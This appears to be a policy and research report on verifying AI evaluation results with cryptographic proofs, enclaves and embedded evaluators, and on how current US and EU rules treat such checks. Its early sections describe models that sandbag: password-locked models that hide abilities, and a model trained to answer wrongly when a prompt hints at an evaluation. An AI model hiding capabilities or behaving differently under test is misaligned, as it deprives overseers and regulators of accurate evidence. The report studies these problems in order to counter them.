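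This method needs examples of honest behavior, which are hard to get from a model that hides its ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. When Le and colleagues worked without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden dangerous knowledge.

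Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability. After a model had further training designed to protect its password lock, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the lost accuracy. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four points of the original model's. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks the ability.

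Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could find hidden abilities without knowing where to look. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify the underperforming ones. After 160 hours studying transcripts, prompts and internal signals, the second team had classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours, when it was allowed to train the models, it had classified two correctly.

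Elicitation worked much better than detection. In both underperforming models, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task, although the researchers learned this about one of the models only after the exercise. That model underperformed only on hacking. Training it on other tasks had no effect on its hacking score, while training it on one hacking demonstration raised the score by 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the demonstration apparently also taught the model something new.

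Honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case, so a rise in the score is poor evidence of deception. This problem matters less for measuring capability, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model would get the same improvement. Taylor and colleagues caution that locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

### Models that recognize a test

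A model can hide an ability selectively only if something in the prompt distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which frontier models showed awareness of being tested and behaved differently. Le and colleagues trained a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It got 85% of questions right without such a hint and 4% with one, even though it had not seen the wording of the test hints in training. Because the researchers trained this behavior deliberately, the result shows that it is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

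Evaluators can check the prompt for obvious hints, but many test items are recognizable as tests anyway. For example, ordinary users rarely ask a model to find a code hidden on a practice server. The developer could also use a secret system prompt to tell the model that it is being tested. It can rule this out by proving that it used the same committed system prompt for the evaluation as for its customers.

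An evaluator can also write two versions of each task, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the scores. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one is less informative because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

### Letting the evaluator choose the elicitation

The developer can commit to the weights first and let the evaluator choose the prompts, scaffold, tools and number of attempts afterward, so that the developer cannot pick a weak elicitation. If the evaluator tries three setups and the developer proves scores of 12%, 19% and 35%, the best lower bound on the model's capability is 35%.

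The highest of several scores is partly luck, so the evaluator should use half of the tasks to choose the best elicitation method and the other half to measure its score.

Finding a good way to elicit a model's capabilities takes time and requires reading what the model writes. Starace notes that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it evaluated, and still treats its published results as lower bounds. An evaluator who receives only proved grades has little information for improving the elicitation. It would be better to develop the elicitation through ordinary access to the model and have the developer prove only the final run. A proved score much lower than the evaluator had seen before would suggest that the developer had committed to a different model.

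This arrangement can close most of the gap that comes from poor prompts and scaffolds. It doesn't help if the developer has already trained the model to fail at the whole category of task. Keeping the questions secret prevents training on those questions, but the developer can usually guess the subject. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness against such training a very difficult open problem. The security hardware it proposes for AI chips could record how a developer trained a model, but it is also hard to check those records for this kind of training without exposing the developer's secrets.

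### Proving that fine-tuning took place

Since fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities best, an evaluator could send demonstrations of the dangerous task after the commitment and require the developer to train the model on them before the test. But a developer that wants a low score could train it badly, such as by stopping too early.

Liang and colleagues built zkLLMPoT to certify the results of training. It proves how well the committed model predicts the auditor's texts and can compare the model with an earlier committed version, but it does not prove the training run itself. The evaluator could hold back some demonstrations and require the fine-tuned model to predict them clearly better than the original does.

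The measure is the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the correct tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each one. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on biomedical text reduced the loss from 1.32 to 0.99. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%, a difference large enough to show up easily in a proof.

For a text of 512 tokens, the reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, run on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models. Nobody timed a complete proof for a fine-tuned model.

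A lower loss shows that training had some effect, but the model may have learned the style of the demonstrations without getting better at the task. The proof also does not show that the trained model came from the original. A developer could commit to an unrelated, weaker model and train that one on the demonstrations, and its low score would not be evidence of what the original can do.

LoRA is one way to connect a fine-tuned model to the original. It is a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and trains a small addition, so a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W+AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. If $W$ has 5,120 rows and columns and the narrow dimension is 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 164,000 numbers, compared with 26 million in $W$. The developer could make a separate commitment to the addition and prove every answer against both commitments. A high score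 would then be a valid lower bound on the original model's capability, however the developer found $A$ and $B$, as long as finding them stayed within the budget.

A low score could still result from bad training. To rule this out, the developer has to prove the training steps. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system for proving these steps in LoRA, including the backward pass, which calculates how each trained number should change. Proofs of training have so far been very slow. Liang and colleagues cite 882 seconds for one step on an image model with 10 million parameters, so fifty steps would take about 12 hours.

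Fine-tuning on one demonstration might take few enough steps that proving it would be practical. The backward pass takes up to twice as many multiplications as the forward pass. If proving time grew in proportion, fifty steps on a 4,096-token demonstration would take about four hours for Qwen2.5-32B at Sable's speed. This estimate is crude because training needs more numerical precision than running a model, and Sable doesn't prove training.

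A proved run of the evaluator's own fine-tuning recipe would make a low score much more informative, at least for abilities hidden behind locks like the eleven that fine-tuning opened. It would still miss an ability with stronger protection. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write demonstrations of skills that people don't have, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered.

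### What an attacker with a stated budget could reach

Instead of asking what a model could do under any conditions, an evaluator can consider a particular attacker. The budget might be access through the public interface, no fine-tuning, a million tokens per attempt and 100 attempts per task. This makes the set $E_B$ much smaller, but the evaluator still cannot test every prompt and scaffold in it. An upper bound therefore needs a margin $m$ for what the attacker might find and the evaluator missed:

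$$\mathrm{Cap}_B(W)\le s_{\text{best}}+m,$$

where $s_{\text{best}}$ is the highest score that the evaluator reached, after allowing for sampling error. The developer can prove $s_{\text{best}}$, but the margin is a judgment based on past experience. With a margin of 28 points, the largest gap that Starace found, a proved score of 12% would mean a capability of at most 40%. That is reassuring if the limit is 50% and useless if it is 20%. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% would have broken this bound anyway.

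*Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers to show a large margin of safety, because better scaffolds may appear after a model's release. This is easy to do for GPT-2, which is too weak to be dangerous with any plausible scaffold, but much harder for a model that already completes part of an attack.

The evaluator can measure part of the margin for token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score as a curve over the number of tokens. They use the change in score over the last doubling of tokens to estimate how fast it is still rising. A rise from 40% to 43% corresponds to about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so an attacker with ten times the evaluator's budget might reach about 53% if the trend continued. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it could also come from a scaffold that uses long transcripts badly or a model that hides an ability.

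The bound is credible only if the evaluator is better at elicitation than the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can have advantages such as fine-tuning access and versions of the model without safety training. They doubt that current evaluations achieve it. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights, and a government with its own specialists might match the evaluator even without the weights.

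A limit on what human attackers could elicit within a stated budget does not limit what a model could do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart note that a misaligned model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

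## What regulators and outside researchers could rely on

A proof can't establish how much margin to allow for what an evaluator missed, so anyone who acts on a proved score has to get that judgment elsewhere. An assurance is a conclusion that a named party may draw from a result, together with the assumptions that party must accept. The same proof gives different people different assurances. For example, a regulator that drew the random number for the seeds knows that the developer didn't choose it, but a researcher who reads the result a year later has to assume that the regulator and the developer didn't collude.

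| User | What a full proof lets them conclude | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator checking a reported score | The weights behind $C$ earned this score on these questions under this grading rule | $C$ belongs to the product in question, and the test could have revealed the ability |
| A researcher checking a published benchmark | The same | The questions are good and were not in the training data, and nobody picked the seeds |
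| A customer asking whether the tested model is the one served | This answer came from the weights that earned the score | The prompt and filters match the tested ones, and unchecked answers come from the same weights |

### The regulator and the researcher

A regulator can already order a developer to hand over its test logs, or send an inspector to watch a run. But a developer can edit logs, and an inspector cannot see which weights a server has loaded. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple criticize current evaluations because outsiders cannot be confident that a result came from the model in question, or that the developer left the model unchanged afterward. A proof solves the first of these problems and produces a file that a court or a foreign regulator can check years later.

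The proof does not identify a product. The regulator could require the developer to state in a signed filing which commitment belongs to which product, and then check that statement against the product's live answers.

A researcher has no such powers and has to worry more about whether the test questions have leaked, because a proof can confirm a score even if the model memorized the answers. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Researchers cause some of the leaks themselves. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that 42% of the papers examined may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through ordinary use, for a total of 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

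Secret questions prevent this, but then the researcher can't judge their quality. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor check the quality of a hidden benchmark, which requires the researcher to trust the auditor as well.

### From the tested model to the served one

Customers have reason to ask which model they are getting. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the commercial services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

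Statistical audits can find such deviations without a proof, by comparing a service's answers with those of a known model. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the returned text, but the auditor must run the advertised model locally, which is impossible if its weights are confidential. Substitution is hardest for the test to detect when a provider uses a cheaper model for a small share of requests. The auditor must also allow for legitimate differences in how providers run the same model.

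A proof can link the test to the service without the weights, if the same commitment appears in both:

1. The developer registers the commitment $C$ that earned the score, along with commitments to the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings.
2. For every live answer, the service records a commitment to the question, the answer and the settings it used.
3. Later, the customer or a regulator draws some of these answers at random and demands proofs.
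4. The verifier checks each proof against the registered commitments.

The checks have to use answers the service has already given. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize specially constructed audit questions and send only those to the real model.

The number of checks needed to catch a dishonest provider depends heavily on whether the service runs the integer model. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, and that model picks a different token at 25% of positions. If the service runs the committed integer model and always picks the most probable token, an honest provider never fails a check. A proof of one random token exposes the dishonest provider 2.5% of the time, and 119 proofs give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

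If the service runs the floating-point original instead, even an honest provider sometimes fails. If it fails 8% of the time, roughly the rate at which FlashProve's integer version disagrees with the 16-bit model, the substitution raises the failure rate only to 9.7%. Distinguishing these rates with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 3,000 proofs, and the evidence is statistical because no single failure shows that the provider cheated. A developer that wants customers to rely on the link should therefore serve the model used in its proofs.

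Song's FlashProve-Next is another option because it proves the floating-point service itself. Its default thresholds are too loose for grading but work well for detecting substitute models.

The weights are only part of what customers use. A system prompt can tell the model to refuse questions about chemistry, and a filter can block an answer after the model has written it. If the developer tested the model with both and later removed them, $C$ would stay the same and every proof about the weights would remain valid. Business customers often write their own system prompts, so no evaluation can cover every version in use. The developer can prove which prompt it tested, but those customers have to judge how much their own prompts differ from it.

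If a developer tests a model on Monday and fine-tunes it on Thursday, the new weights have a new commitment and no score. The registry should therefore show the dates on which each commitment was in service. A verifier can tell from the commitments that the weights have changed, but not by how much. Even a short fine-tuning run can matter. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, one hacking demonstration raised a model's score by 35 points. The developer has to repeat the test after an update unless it can show that the update is harmless.

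### What Anthropic proposes

According to Razzaq, Anthropic lists four uses for FlashProve. Users could check where a text came from, and AI companies could detect tampering with their own servers. Regulators could confirm that hardware is serving answers to users, which would help enforce limits on the pace of AI development. Regulators could also require providers to serve only approved models. Constantin adds that evaluators could confirm they are testing the model that customers get. Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

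Developers have their own reason to adopt the technology, because it can be used against tampering. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes this point about insiders who might interfere with a deployed model, and notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

The two uses for regulators need more than FlashProve. A proof shows that certain weights produce an answer, but not which chip computed it. The developer could generate an answer in one data center and prove it in another. A proof also doesn't cover work that nobody asks the developer to prove. Suppose the chips in a data center can generate 500,000 tokens a second, and the developer can account for 350,000 with answers from approved models. The other 30% of the capacity might be idle or training a new model.

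A regulator therefore needs an independent record of everything the chips send and receive. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to create one. Its design includes checking that a data center deploys only models on an approved list. Inspectors would rerun samples of the record on computers with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are a tentative backup in case they mature enough to become the better choice. Rerunning takes far less computation than proving, but the weights have to be on the inspection computers, so both sides must trust those machines.

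### The double-blind pilot

In all the proof systems described so far, the developer has to read the questions. The pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026 kept the questions secret from the developer. It ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, inside an enclave on one H100 GPU. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

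Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. This party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special control over it.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed list of hashes of its software. The request includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old list. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
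3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
4. Either party may black out parts of its code. A program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both parties approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases the results to whomever they agreed on.

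The signature comes from a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees, so a user who considers such collusion unlikely can have great confidence in the guarantees.

The pilot offered weaker protection than this argument suggests. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so it operated the computer that was supposed to keep the prompts hidden from it. Google's services also signed and verified the report about the software. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and nobody outside Google could inspect it or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash either, because the build uses private signing keys. The evaluator AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the setup. Trask and colleagues plan to revisit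 these weaknesses.

Enclaves are also much faster than secure multiparty computation, a purely cryptographic way to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the model's owner. Rajore and colleagues found that an enclave slowed Llama-2-7B by only about 1%. When they tried secure multiparty computation, each question took 12.3 seconds instead of 0.05. For a test of 5,153 questions, the two parties' computers would have had to exchange about 199 terabytes of data. The method also assumed that both sides ran the agreed program faithfully.

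An enclave result is less useful to people who weren't involved, because they have to trust the chip, the cloud company and the two parties' review of the code. It also doesn't show what happens to the model afterward. A developer and an evaluator could combine the two methods. While the weights are in the enclave, the approved software could compute the commitment $C$ from them and sign it together with the score. The developer would then prove that a sample of its live answers came from the weights committed to in $C$. The questions would stay secret, and customers could check that the developer was using the tested weights.

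### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company says it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Outside evaluators would see this information and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

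OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An embedded evaluator can change the question being asked, which no proof system can do. If a model scores suspiciously low on a hacking test, the evaluator can read the transcripts, notice that a tool was broken and write a better test. It can also study questions that have no score. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

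However, readers of that assessment have to take much of it on trust. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

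Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough to deserve this trust. It shares a research center with employees of AI companies, some of its staff have close social ties to them, and it has too few people. Its authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes. Gyges wrote this in September, before the access began, but the redactions support part of the concern because they prevent readers from judging the evidence themselves.

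If METR's conclusion rested on a test score, Anthropic could prove that score without revealing the transcripts, and readers would no longer have to take METR's word for it. The proof would also provide some of the repeatability that, according to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman considers important alongside access. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together, so a proof that the numbers are genuine would not show which interpretation is right.

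### What current rules require

The main rules for frontier models require developers to describe their safety tests, but none requires a cryptographic proof or states what legal weight one would have.

| Rule | What developers disclose about tests | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results | Not required |
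| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public safety frameworks and evaluations of capabilities and risks | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Public, machine-readable summaries of assessments and results | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

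SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before it deploys a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the report must also describe the role of any third-party evaluators. A developer could voluntarily attach a proof to this report. The law already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the proof would mainly help people detect violations. An earlier draft also required annual audits from 2030. The California State Assembly said the late date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

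Illinois is the first of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The public gets only a "high-level summary", which the developer must post within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

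An Illinois auditor could probably accept a proof as evidence that the developer ran a promised test on particular weights. The proof would be more useful to the public, since the auditor can already demand the logs. The requirement for machine-readable summaries comes closest to calling for such a proof. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its purpose as making claims about models easier to verify. A summary could include the commitment, the question list's fingerprint and a link to the proof, which anyone could then check automatically. But auditors must follow generally accepted standards, and none yet covers proved evaluations.

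The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, focuses more on the quality of tests. For the most capable models, it calls for elicitation that matches what likely attackers could do. The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Proofs would fit easily into this requirement. A public beacon could choose the five samples after the developer has committed to all the model's answers, and the developer could then prove that the samples are genuine. But if 5% of the answers were false, five samples would include a false one only 23% of the time.

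An audit under these laws, like a proof, can confirm that a developer did what it promised even if it promised very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 sets no minimum for a company's commitments. A company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of a developer's evaluations and risk reports. That evaluator could object to a weak test, a problem that a proof would not reveal.

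### Distrust and weak tests

Proofs are most valuable when neither side will accept the other's people or machines, and two rival governments are the clearest example. One would not let the other's inspectors into its data centers, and the other would not trust an enclave on a chip that its rival might have altered. Petrie and colleagues observe that it is extremely difficult to find a third party that all major powers would trust. They propose a tamper-proof chip enclosure instead, but every side would have to monitor its supply chain. Each government would find it much easier to trust a verifier program it wrote itself.

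Governments would most want to know that a rival's model lacks dangerous abilities, but a proved score gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Petrie and colleagues add that it is hard to list all the worrying abilities in advance. Proofs work better for claims about which model was used, such as a claim that a random sample of a data center's answers came from a model both sides have already examined.

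The main argument against proofs is that they could make weak tests seem more credible. A developer could announce a "cryptographically verified" score of 12% on a hacking test run with poor tools, while an evaluator inside the company might believe the true figure is nearer 35% but be unable to publish the evidence. Many readers would probably find the proved number more convincing. No study has measured this effect, but developers have an obvious incentive to exploit it if they can choose which results to prove.

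The limits of current systems make the problem worse. Proving a confidential model's results on short multiple-choice tests already takes little compute, but proving its results on long agent tasks is not yet feasible. The first proved safety results will therefore probably come from multiple-choice tests, which are weak evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack by itself. If regulators favored proved results, they could push developers toward the tests that matter least.

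Regulators could reduce this risk by letting the evaluator choose the test and the elicitation method, and by requiring developers to publish both with the score. They should also not accept an exam in place of an agent test just because the exam's result comes with a proof. A regulator that had to choose between proofs and embedded evaluators would learn more about a model's dangers from the evaluators, because they can replace a test that turns out to be too easy. Proofs are the better choice when a developer or a government refuses to let evaluators in, or when the people who need convincing don't trust the evaluators.
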